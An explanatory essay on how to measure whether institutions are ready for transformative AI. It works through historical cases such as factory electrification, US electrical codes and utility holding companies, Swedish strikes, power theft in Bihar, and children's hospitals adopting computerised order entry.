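# Observable indicators that institutions are ready to absorb transformative AI

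## What does it mean for institutions to be ready for a technology?

Institutional readiness is the ability of a society's courts, regulators, public agencies and firms to gain from a new technology and to limit the damage it does as it spreads. Researchers look for signs of this ability in advance, such as how well regulators are staffed, what skills workers have, or how agencies acted in earlier emergencies. Electricity, computing, motor vehicles and mass media all spread widely, with good results in some places and crises, deaths or political damage in others. Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring changes on that scale or a larger one, so it would be useful for governments to know which features of institutions explain the difference in results.

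Many people say that governments are unready for AI. In The Straits Times' *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026), a Reuters interview from September, Gates said that no government is ready for the changes AI will bring, and warned of lost jobs, attacks and addiction to AI companions. Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, had reported a similar verdict from a United Nations panel in July. Such verdicts are hard to act on or refute without a description of a government that would count as ready. Rosman (2026), in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, comes closer by advising South Africa to stress-test its economic policies and build an independent capacity to evaluate AI. An outsider could check whether South Africa had done either. It is much harder to know whether countries that take such steps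 fare better, and a checklist is worth little without some evidence that they do.

### Arrival, use and absorption

Most of the technologies at issue are general-purpose, meaning that people use them across most of the economy, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the economy and society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, would be an extreme case. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which has used a definition of this kind since 2016, found that most people misread it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. One relies on "radical changes" to welfare, wealth or power but sets no standard for what is radical.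 This vagueness makes readiness hard to measure, because nobody can say whether institutions are ready without some idea of how large a change they must absorb.

Engineers grade the maturity of inventions on a scale of "technology readiness levels". Webster and Gardner (2019), in *Aligning technology and institutional readiness*, argue that this scale should be part of a broader concept of institutional readiness, because a device's maturity does not explain how organisations come to adopt it.

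Diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users, has two parts, adoption lag and intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured both for 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They began by observing that diffusion curves, such as the number of telephone lines relative to national income, have roughly the same shape everywhere. If a country's curve lies further to the right, the country got the technology later, and the size of that shift is its adoption lag. If the curve lies lower, the country uses the technology less even in the long run, and the size of that shift gives its intensity of use.

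The average adoption lag was 42 years, falling from 130 years for spinning machinery invented in 1779 to 6 years for the internet. It fell faster outside the West, so the gap in arrival times narrowed. But the gap in intensity of use was wider for recent inventions than for old ones, and non-Western countries averaged about 47% of the Western level. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the two trends together account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

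A technology can therefore reach nearly every country and still be used much less in some than in others. The finding doesn't explain why, because the intensity figure combines everything specific to a country and a technology, including missing roads, scarce credit and interest groups that use politics to hold an invention back. Comin and Mestieri take no position on which of these matters most. They also had to discard about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. Heavy use also doesn't guarantee good results, since a country with many cars may also have many road injuries.

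Absorption refers to the benefits a society gains from a technology and the harms it suffers or avoids. It differs greatly between places, and one possible explanation is institutional capacity, which is the ability of courts, regulators, agencies, firms and other organisations to notice problems, decide, enforce and adjust.

### Ready for which outcome?

Absorption can go well in one respect and badly in another. Output per worker may rise, or firms may spend heavily on equipment with little gain. New machinery causes accidents until people learn to make it safe. Lending to a fashionable industry or by newly permitted methods can end in a financial crisis. The gains may reach most households or stay with a few owners, and control of a new medium may strengthen either a government or its opponents. The same technology can make a country richer and less free, so calling institutions "ready"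 means little without specifying which outcome is meant and over what period.

Some work on AI looks only at the harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A country that kept AI out altogether might do well by that standard, but it would forgo the medical and economic gains. A full account of absorption has to include those gains.

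It is also hard to say how much readiness is enough. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed a way to measure how well a country could withstand cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks that AI makes easier. They assess vulnerability (background conditions that expose a society to harm), coping capacity (resources for responding immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce long-term risk). When they tried the framework on Australia, they found gaps in cybersecurity staffing and in stockpiles for health emergencies. They could not say whether Australia's resilience was adequate, because there is no agreed standard of adequacy and many of their data sources were themselves rankings. Rankings only compare countries with each other, so if Gates is right that no government is ready, even the top-ranked country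 is not ready.

### What a readiness indicator has to show

A readiness indicator is something measurable before a technology spreads that is supposed to predict how well a society will absorb it. The word "readiness" commits its user to a fairly specific claim, which a simple equation makes plain:

outcome = a + b(exposure) + c(capacity) + d(exposure × capacity)

In this model, the outcome equals a + b × exposure + c × capacity + d × exposure × capacity, where exposure is how far the technology has spread and capacity is the institutional feature in question. The outcome is a when both are zero. Each unit of exposure changes the outcome by b when capacity is zero, and each unit of capacity changes it by c when the technology is absent. More generally, one more unit of exposure changes the outcome by b + d × capacity, so d is how much each unit of capacity changes the effect of the technology.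 Statisticians call d an interaction effect. The claim of readiness is a claim about d, which should be negative if the outcome is a harm and positive if it is a benefit.

A made-up example shows why the other terms don't measure readiness. Suppose a weak state (capacity 0) has 60 accidental deaths a year per 100,000 people and a strong state (capacity 1) has 40. A new machine then spreads fully through both, taking exposure from 0 to 1, and the rate rises to 90 in the weak state and 70 in the strong one. The machine added 30 deaths per 100,000 in each state, so d is zero. The strong state still has fewer deaths, but only because it was safer before the machine arrived. Someone who saw only the later figures would wrongly conclude that its institutions had handled the machine better. If the strong state's rate had risen only from 40 to 45, d would be −25, and that difference could be called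 readiness.

The effects of wealth can be mistaken for those of institutions, because rich countries tend to have capable institutions and also better hospitals, newer equipment and more educated users. If these other advantages, and not the institutions, reduce the harm from a new technology, a measure of court quality will appear to interact with exposure only because it tracks income. Adding income to the equation as a separate term does not solve this problem. The analyst also has to add income multiplied by exposure and check whether any of d remains.

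Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the units. Suppose a machine raises accidental deaths by half everywhere, from 60 to 90 in the weak state and from 40 to 60 in the strong one. The strong state has the smaller increase in deaths, 20 rather than 30, but the percentage increase is the same in both. Both measures are valid, but a researcher who tries both and reports only the more favorable one has shown very little.

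Countries also influence their own exposure. Firms may invest where courts are reliable, and a government that doubts its inspectors may hold a technology back. Cases of high exposure and low capacity, which are the most useful for estimating d, will then be scarce and probably unusual in other ways. Comin and Mestieri preferred a model of diffusion to an ordinary regression of productivity on adoption because adoption is not independent of a country's other circumstances. Studies of institutions have this problem with both the technology and the institutions.

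### Four kinds of indicator

The candidates differ mainly in how close they come to watching an institution do its job.

Measures of general capacity describe a state regardless of the technology. They cover how much tax it collects relative to national income, whether its public services treat people impartially, how corrupt its officials are, and its enforcement capacity, meaning how far it applies its rules in practice, as shown by courts and inspections. One advantage is that the data often exist for years before a technology arrives. But richer countries tend to score better on these measures, so they are the most open to the objection about wealth.

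Formal compliance means having the required laws, plans and bodies on paper. It is easy to count, and a government can produce much of it quickly. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of national control over AI, Tran (2026) points out that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. Tran treats an official announcement as evidence that an agency has a mandate, but looks for other evidence that the agency works, such as an evaluation of what it did.

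A third group of indicators tracks complementary change, meaning the new skills, workflows and organisation that a technology needs before it brings benefits or becomes safe. For defence against AI-assisted hacking, Gandhi and colleagues suggest looking at how widely organisations install security updates and at the supply of cybersecurity professionals, which might be approximated by the number of users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Update installation measures readiness fairly directly, but the number of GitHub users is a weak proxy because plenty of programmers know little about security. The changes needed also differ between technologies, and people often discover which one was missing only after they have begun to use the technology.

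That leaves how an institution performed when demands on it rose sharply, such as how long patients waited during an epidemic or whether an agency found and corrected its own mistake. The useful quantity is headroom, the gap between an institution's current load and the most it can handle. Two courts may decide cases equally fast today even though one has no spare judges and could not keep up if filings doubled. Tran wants records that follow a complaint to someone with authority and then to a correction, and finds that the national indicators of the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank largely don't measure this. As Tran also says, an institution without such records may still have the capacity, but an outsider has no reason to assume it does.

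### Tests for an indicator

An indicator of any of these kinds must pass three tests before it deserves much trust. It must be measurable before the technology spreads. It must predict outcomes better than income alone does, and do so through its interaction with the technology, not just because places that score well started out better off. It must also work on cases that weren't used to select it, such as another country or a later technology.

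An indicator should also be hard to fake. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. If a high place in an AI readiness index brings investment, or a passing score brings permission to deploy, governments will try to raise the score, which is often easier than building the capacity it is meant to measure.

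Performance under load is the hardest of these tests to fake, but no one can observe how an institution performs under the load of a new technology until the technology arrives. An analyst who wants to measure readiness earlier has to use performance under some other strain, such as a flood or a banking panic, and the results may not carry over. Surprise exercises, including Rosman's stress tests, are a fair compromise, provided that the people being tested do not write the scenario.

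Measurements also go out of date. Gandhi and colleagues concede that their framework captures resilience at a single moment, although the social processes behind it keep changing. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to companies and to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and measures what companies contribute over time. This is probably the right direction for a technology that changes within months, though a record of contributions does not show how much harm they prevented.

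### Why history is weak evidence

Indicators can be tested against past technologies, but the evidence is limited. There have been few general-purpose technologies. Comparing many countries adds observations, but these are far from independent because countries import the same machines and copy each other's laws. Data are also incomplete. Even for diffusion, which is much easier to measure than absorption, Comin and Mestieri had data on all 25 technologies they studied for only nine countries.

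Indicators chosen in hindsight can mislead, because a historian who knows which countries did well can nearly always find something they had in common. If a researcher tests 40 features unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance, about two will pass by chance. The remedy is to choose the indicator using one set of cases and test it on another, but there are seldom enough technologies to provide a second set.

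The timing of a measurement also matters. Many of the institutions that now keep a technology safe were created because it had hurt people, so anyone who measures them late in the process will mistake a response to harm for readiness. This error can run in either direction. A strict inspectorate may look like the cause of a good safety record, or, if the worst-hit places built the strictest inspectorates, strictness may appear to be associated with disaster.

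How quickly a technology arrives may also matter. When an invention took a century to reach a country, people there could have watched what it did elsewhere and built their institutions accordingly. A lag of six years leaves much less time for that. Institutions that were only quick to learn may have been good enough for spinning machinery, so the older cases plausibly understate how much it matters to have capacity in place beforehand. But AI could also make advance capacity matter less, because it can add to capacity itself. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of AI-enhanced cyber defence. In the equation, this means that exposure may raise capacity while the technology is still spreading.

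There is still little direct evidence from AI to address these doubts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many measures for building resilience are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation. Historical comparisons are still worth making, but some are much better than others. In the best ones, something unrelated to the quality of institutions, such as the course of a river or the route of a cable, determined which places got the technology first, and records of those institutions survive from before it arrived.

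## Which institutions made electricity safe and productive?

American factories used electric motors from 1883, but manufacturing as a whole gained little from them until after the First World War. The physical harms came sooner, in the 1880s, when electric lights set mills on fire and overhead wires killed people in the street. In the 1930s, many of the companies that financed the power network collapsed. Different institutions mattered for each of these outcomes, so this section covers them separately, starting with the slow arrival of the benefits.

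### From shafts to wires

*The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David, set out the standard explanation for why electric motors were slow to raise productivity. It attributed the delay mostly to how people had built their factories, and used the example to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity either.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire plant. Workers also spent much of their time oiling the shafts and tightening the belts.

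At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but little had changed inside the building. The next step was "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines. The last was "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. They could build lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and they could alter one department without shutting down the others. These changes were worth much more than the energy they saved.

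Few factory owners made these changes quickly. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. People also had to learn how to build the new kind, and some of that skill could come only from experience. David explains in his 1990 essay, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, that designers had to work out the details in many industries and places, and that this work produced a body of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers.

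David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that electric motors made up well under 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity of American manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. The share passed one half around 1920 and was nearly 80% by 1929. For some three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. The series that Devine reproduces imply that output rose by 64% in that decade while hours worked fell by 5%.

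Electrification was only part of the reason. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer, which suited the new factories. They show that capital became more productive in the industries that electrified more, but this is a correlation between industries. Evidence on individual factories is scarce because the original census records no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses state labour reports from North Carolina covering 1905 to 1926.

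Counting motors on individual machines would have predicted the productivity boom of the 1920s better than measuring electrification as a whole. David found a strong association between these motors and that decade's productivity growth, and their share of factory power was already rising by about 26% a year between 1899 and 1914. But this sign of complementary change only became available once electricity was spreading, so a government could have used it to track absorption but not to judge whether the country was ready at the start.

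### Engineers or inventors?

An observer could have measured engineering education much earlier. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that it largely determines which countries gain from a general-purpose technology. He thinks most of the benefit comes late, as ordinary firms in many industries learn to use the technology. For this they need plenty of competent engineers who share standard methods, and a country can have these without having the best inventors. The more familiar view is that a country pulls ahead early, by dominating new industries and collecting high profits until its rivals catch up.

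The United States and Germany before 1914 are a useful test because the two views favour different countries. Germany dominated synthetic dyes, exported far more electrical equipment than the United States, and had many of the world's leading scientists. The United States had a broad system of practical engineering education, including colleges that Congress had supported since 1862 to teach agriculture and the "mechanic arts". By 1914 output per person was considerably higher in the United States, as Ding's theory predicts.

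This is weaker evidence about electricity than it seems. Ding's account of the period is mainly about machine tools and interchangeable parts, since factories had not yet gained much from electric power. Stephen Broadberry's *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998) compares output per worker by sector and finds that American manufacturing was already far ahead of Britain and Germany in the 1870s, and had not pulled further away from Germany by the First World War. If engineering education made the difference, the gap should have widened as the technology spread. The 1920s might have been a better test, but Germany began that decade recovering from a lost war and going through hyperinflation.

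Engineering education is a reasonable candidate for an indicator because it preceded the gains and enrolments are easy to count. But comparing two countries that differed in so many other ways can't show how much it contributed.

### Who paid for the fires?

Electric lighting reached New England's textile mills around 1880 and soon started fires. By an often-repeated count, 65 insured mills had 23 electrical fires in six months. Many of these mills belonged to mutual insurance companies, which were owned by the mill owners and had long inspected their members' buildings. The insurers could trace the fires to causes such as poor insulation, write wiring rules and make cover depend on following them. Fire insurers in New York issued their own rules in the early 1880s.

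By 1895 the United States had five competing electrical codes. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers met the following year to combine them, and they produced the National Electrical Code of 1897. Insurers enforced the code through their policies, and many cities later made it law. Inspectors also needed a way to judge products, because they couldn't tell by looking at a wire whether its insulation would last. William Henry Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair for insurers, opened a testing laboratory with their money in 1894. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies electrical goods.

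The code and the laboratory were both responses to harm, and came more than a decade after the first mill fires. No electrical code existed in 1880, but the insurers' inspectors were already at work, and they had a direct interest in finding out what caused a fire. A more general indicator may therefore be whether those who pay for damage also employ people able to trace its cause. But this is one case with no comparison group. A proper test would compare mills that had such insurers with mills that didn't, and even that might mislead, since careful owners were probably more likely to join.

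New York was slow to protect people from electrocution. In 1884 the state legislature ordered companies to bury their wires in the largest cities, but the companies delayed and went to court. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, in front of a large crowd. Within months city workers were cutting down poles and wires. The law had been in place for five years before there was much enforcement. During that time, the number of miles of wire that companies had buried would have shown that the city was unprepared, even though the state's laws made it look ready.

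Fire insurers had no comparable reason to worry about linemen being killed, which may partly explain why a national safety code for work on power lines came so much later. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, began writing one only in 1913, around the time state laws were starting to make employers pay for injuries at work.

### Beyond the commissions' reach

The institutions that made electricity cheap also made financial abuse possible. David and Wright note that electricity rates fell sharply in real terms after 1914–1917. They credit this partly to political changes that freed utilities from town governments and helped holding companies with large regional networks raise capital.

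State commissions took over much of the towns' role. Wisconsin and New York gave commissions power over electricity rates in 1907, and most other states followed. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, had called for state regulation as early as 1898. He preferred it to dealing with city politicians and thought it might prevent public ownership.

A state commission could examine the books of a company that sold power in its state, but a holding company usually sold no power. It owned shares in companies that did, often in many states, and other holding companies might own it. Some holding companies charged their subsidiaries high fees for management and engineering, which customers ended up paying.

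An example with invented figures shows why these structures were fragile. Suppose an operating company has $100 million of assets, funded half by bonds paying 5% interest and half by voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying roughly half the shares for $25 million. If the holding company raises half of that by selling its own 5% bonds, a second holding company can control the first for only $6.25 million. If the operating company's earnings before interest then fall from $6 million to $3.5 million, it pays its $2.5 million of interest and has $1 million left for shareholders. The first holding company gets $500,000 of this but owes $625,000 on its own bonds, so it defaults. The operating company is still profitable, and the state commission would see nothing wrong with it.

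By 1932 eight holding companies controlled about three quarters of the privately owned electricity industry. Insull's largest holding company, Middle West Utilities, went into receivership that April. Investors in Insull companies lost heavily, but the companies that supplied Chicago with power kept running. A jury acquitted Insull of fraud in 1934. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and led to the break-up of most of the large systems.

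Congress passed the 1935 Act in response to the collapse. The state commissions existed before the collapse and did little to prevent it, so counting commissions would have been a poor way to predict which states' investors were safe. It is also unclear how much the commissions lowered prices. Gregg Jarrell (1978), in *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry*, found that the states that regulated early had lower electricity prices than other states before regulation, and that their prices and profits rose afterwards.

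A more useful measure would have been how much of the industry was owned by companies that no regulator could inspect, and how much those companies had borrowed. At least some of this could have been known in the 1920s. The Senate ordered a full investigation of the holding companies in 1928, four years before Insull's collapsed, but the investigators had no power to restrain the companies and did not finish until 1935.

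### Strikes along the Western Line

None of these American cases has a good comparison group, but Sweden provides one because geography strongly influenced which places got power first. The Swedish state built large hydroelectric plants at Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, choosing the sites mainly for their waterfalls and their place in a planned national network. It then connected the plants with a power line called the Western Line, and parishes that happened to lie between them got early access to electricity.

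Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, used this to study strikes in 2,470 parishes up to 1920. They compared 192 parishes along the line with the rest of the country, before and after connection, controlling for permanent differences between parishes and for events that affected a whole county in a given period. In 1900, before the line existed, the two groups had workforces of similar size and no statistically significant difference in strikes.

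Connection to electricity raised strike activity by about 11%, measured using the logarithm of one plus the number of strikes. The researchers used this measure because many parishes had no strikes, but it understates the change in the number of strikes. For a parish near the average of 0.3 strikes per period, the estimate implies roughly 0.15 more, an increase of about half. The number of workers on strike rose by some 42%.

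Very little of this was resistance to machines. Strikes for higher wages increased by almost 10%, and strikes against wage cuts or layoffs by only 3%. Molinder and colleagues found only two strikes in the entire record that might count as attempts to block new technology. Connected parishes also gained jobs. Their labour force grew by about 11%, the share of people in farming fell by 2.3 percentage points, and medium-skilled occupations expanded. Employers now needed these workers more, and the workers used that to ask for better pay. A strike reduces the employer's output but may bring the worker a fairer share of the gains, so whether it counts as a harm depends on whose outcome one measures.

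The effect appeared only in parishes that were already relatively industrial in 1900. A readiness indicator needs this kind of interaction effect, which depends on something an observer could have measured beforehand. Industrial employment isn't an institution, but union strength is the obvious institutional candidate, and it also predated the grid. About half of Swedish metalworkers belonged to a union around 1900, while farm labourers had no lasting national union until 1918, and electricity brought no significant increase in farm strikes. But Molinder and colleagues did not test union membership directly, and farm workers were also the ones whose labour electric motors could replace. Either weak unions or replaceable labour could explain why farm workers didn't strike more.

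The Saltsjöbaden Agreement of 1938, in which Swedish unions and employers settled how to bargain and handle disputes, came too late to explain how well Sweden had absorbed electricity. The agreement contributed much to the country's later reputation for industrial peace, but it followed decades of conflict, including a general strike and lockout in 1909 that involved more than 300,000 workers.

### Stolen power in Bihar

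Some places still have trouble absorbing electricity long after it arrives. *The Consequences of Treating Electricity as a Right* (Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, 2020) describes a vicious circle in Bihar, a large Indian state where supply outside the big towns is intermittent. People believe that everyone deserves electricity whether or not they pay, so officials tolerate theft and unpaid bills. The distribution company then loses money on every unit it sells. When government support no longer covers the losses, the company cuts the hours of supply. Everyone on a local line shares the same blackouts, including customers who pay in full, and this strengthens the belief that payment and supply are unrelated.

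In the company's accounts, about 10 of every 100 units of power are lost for technical reasons and another 20 go to illegal connections. The company bills for the remaining 70 and receives payment for about 60. At a household price of roughly 3.8 US cents a unit, it collects 2.3 cents for each unit supplied but pays generators 6.8 cents. Subsidies would bring its revenue to 5.8 cents if they arrived promptly and in full, which they often don't.

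Conditions are worse in the countryside. Burgess and colleagues studied 172 local lines, each serving about 2,500 homes and businesses, mostly in villages and small towns. On average, customers on these lines paid for 38% of the value of their power and had electricity for about 17 hours a day. In large towns, the company collected more than 90% of what customers owed.

The share of power that customers pay for is an attractive indicator of enforcement capacity. It compares metered energy with money received, so it is harder to inflate than a list of laws, and a government can check it before connecting more people. However, it is some guide to whether the company as a whole can maintain supply, but almost no guide to which village will have a blackout. Among the local lines, areas that paid in full got slightly less power than areas that paid nothing, because the company did not match supply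 to payment.

The cause of a low figure can also be unclear. A company may lack the staff to find illegal connections, or politicians may not let it cut anyone off. Burgess and colleagues put most weight on social norms and politics, but their data don't prove what started the pattern. Losses lead to rationing, and poor service probably makes people less willing to pay, so it is unclear which came first in Bihar. The indicator is more useful for predicting the effects of the next expansion. If a company collects 38% of what its rural customers owe, connecting more villages on the same terms will increase its losses and probably reduce the hours of power for the people it already serves.

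## Why did the same computer systems help some organisations and harm others?

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which of their institutions made electricity safe. Computer systems allow closer comparisons, because many organisations adopt the same product within a few years of each other. Several American children's hospitals did so in the 2000s with software for ordering drugs and tests. Deaths rose sharply at one hospital, did not rise at another, and fell at a third.

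### Three hospitals, one supplier

With computerised order entry, a doctor types an order for a drug or a scan instead of writing it on paper, and the software can catch mistakes such as a dangerous dose. Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced such a system throughout the hospital over six days in October 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, examined 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the launch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the launch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

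Seattle Children's Hospital launched its system in 2003. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared 2,533 admissions to the hospital's intensive care unit in the 13 months before the launch and the 13 months after. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 284 of these patients were transfers, the group that had done badly in Pittsburgh. Their mortality fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, but those percentages imply only about 12 deaths before and 10 after.

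Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford followed in November 2007. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reviewed nearly 100,000 discharges between 2001 and 2009, and used data from 42 similar hospitals to estimate how many deaths to expect. According to the hospital's announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), mortality fell by 20%, or about 36 deaths over 18 months. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8% to 40%.

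All three hospitals bought their systems from the same company, Cerner (Healthcare Innovation, *CPOE and Patient Safety*, 2013). But each had to adapt the product to its own routines, and they prepared very differently.

Before the new system, doctors in Pittsburgh wrote orders while a sick child was still on the way to the hospital. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) explains that the system prevented this because it accepted orders only for patients who were already registered. The hospital also lacked working order sets, which are ready-made groups of orders for common situations. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) summarises further problems that outside experts identified. A single order took one or two minutes to enter, and the wireless network slowed down at busy times. The hospital had also moved all its drugs to a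 central pharmacy, including those that keep up a failing patient's blood pressure.

Seattle's managers talked to Pittsburgh's before their launch, and Del Beccaro and colleagues credit these talks with much of Seattle's success. Seattle prepared order sets, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and encouraged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Stanford spent 18 months planning and prepared 300 order sets, Longhurst told Today's Hospitalist in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010). Before the launch, its staff ran the new system in parallel with the paper one. They found they couldn't register critically ill premature babies fast enough, so they left those babies' orders on paper for six months.

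Switching quickly was probably most dangerous for a hospital that had not rehearsed. Many commentators blamed Pittsburgh's six-day rollout for the harm there, but Stanford also switched all at once.

An inspector could have checked most of these things before launch, for instance by timing an urgent order or asking for drugs for a child still in the ambulance. However, the experts drew up their list already knowing which hospital had done badly. A fairer test would score many hospitals in advance and then compare their deaths. The closest to this was a 2010 exercise that Longhurst describes, in which 62 American hospitals entered simulated orders into their systems. The systems gave no warning about half of the orders that would have killed a patient. The six best hospitals used six different suppliers, some of which also served the worst hospitals. This supports Longhurst's view that implementation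 matters more than software, although the exercise measured warnings rather than deaths.

Like other before-and-after studies, the mortality comparisons can't fully separate the effect of the computer systems from other changes. Pittsburgh's five months after launch ran from October to March, so the season may have affected mortality, although it was also higher than in the same months a year earlier. Stanford was changing its intensive-care staffing and introducing rapid response teams at about the same time. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, collected the views of seven specialists and concluded that the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies were "almost non-comparable". The hospitals were also not independent cases. Seattle and Stanford were ready partly because they had learned from Pittsburgh's mistakes, and the first organisation to adopt a technology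 can't learn from others in this way.

Pittsburgh's result was also unusual. Bogale, Derseh and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary healthcare settings*, reviewed 54 studies of electronic records, a broader category that includes order entry. Only two found higher mortality, one of them Han's, and the pooled odds of death were about 6% lower with electronic records. Good preparation doesn't guarantee a gain. Al-Dorzi and colleagues found no change in deaths at an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh that had prepared for a year. They suggest its paper order sets were already so good that the computer had little to improve. A capable organisation may therefore be safer with a new technology but also benefit less from it.

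### What American managers did with computers

To learn whether an organisation's qualities change the effect of computers in general, we need broader evidence than deaths in a few hospitals, such as productivity data. After 1995, productivity growth accelerated in America and slowed in Europe, although computers cost much the same in both places. American firms might have benefited from their surroundings, such as larger markets and lighter regulation, or they might have managed computers better. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) separated these explanations by studying American-owned workplaces in Britain.

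The study used records on more than 11,000 British workplaces from 1995 to 2003. In industries that use information technology (IT) heavily, such as retail and wholesale, doubling a workplace's IT stock was associated with 4.9% higher productivity under American ownership and 1.2% higher productivity under other owners. In the remaining industries, there was no significant difference between American-owned workplaces and the rest.

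Bloom and colleagues used takeovers to check whether American companies had simply bought workplaces that already used computers well. Before a takeover, the workplaces that Americans went on to buy got no more out of their computers than the others. An advantage appeared two or three years afterwards, roughly as one would expect if the new owners needed time to reorganise. However, the samples were small, and the difference between American and other foreign buyers was significant only at the 10% level.

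To find out what the Americans were doing differently, the researchers studied 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers had asked managers how they hired, promoted and rewarded people and dealt with poor performers, and had scored the answers without telling the managers. At a firm with an average score, having 10% more computers per worker was associated with about 1.4% higher sales per worker. At a firm one standard deviation above average, the figure was about 2.8%. Accounting for this interaction between management and computers cut the estimated American advantage by more than half, and what remained was no longer statistically significant. The interaction was still present when the researchers checked whether better-managed firms were just employing more graduates.

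By their rough calculation, the American advantage in using computers could explain about half of the gap in productivity growth between the United States and Europe in the decade after 1995.

Management scores are hard to use as a forecast here because the interviews took place in 2006, at the end of the period the economic data cover (1999 to 2006). Bloom and colleagues assume that management changes slowly, which is plausible, but firms may have improved their management because of what they learned from computers. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, the interaction was significant only at the 10% level. Sales per worker also measures success from the owner's point of view, and staff might take a different view of a firm that is quick to dismiss poor performers.

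### The dip before the gains

The wait after a takeover resembles the long delay before factories gained from electric motors. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a general explanation. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology must also invest in training and new ways of working. Official statistics mostly treat this investment as a cost and do not count what it creates. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are investing and too high once they benefit, which forms a J shape on a graph.

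Suppose a firm has ten workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, or $1 million in total. It buys new software, and two of them spend a year redesigning how everyone works. Output falls to $800,000, so measured productivity falls by 20%. From the second year, all ten are back at their old jobs and produce $1.1 million a year, so the firm has made up its lost output by the end of the third year. If statisticians had counted the redesign as an asset worth $200,000, they would have recorded no fall in the first year and attributed the later gains to that asset. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this type of correction for American computer hardware and software, and estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measures showed.

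Some of the early losses from industrial AI seem to be real and not just a matter of measurement. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021, so its results mostly concern prediction and machine vision systems that predate today's AI agents. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44%, but that estimate applies to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on having people with AI skills, and the researchers don't consider it typical. Factories that used AI also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, which suggests that production itself was disrupted.

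Later results were better, especially for young factories, where the same increase in AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. But these results include only businesses that survived, so they probably overstate AI's benefits. Older factories had the largest losses, about half of which were associated with abandoning structured management practices that had made them productive.

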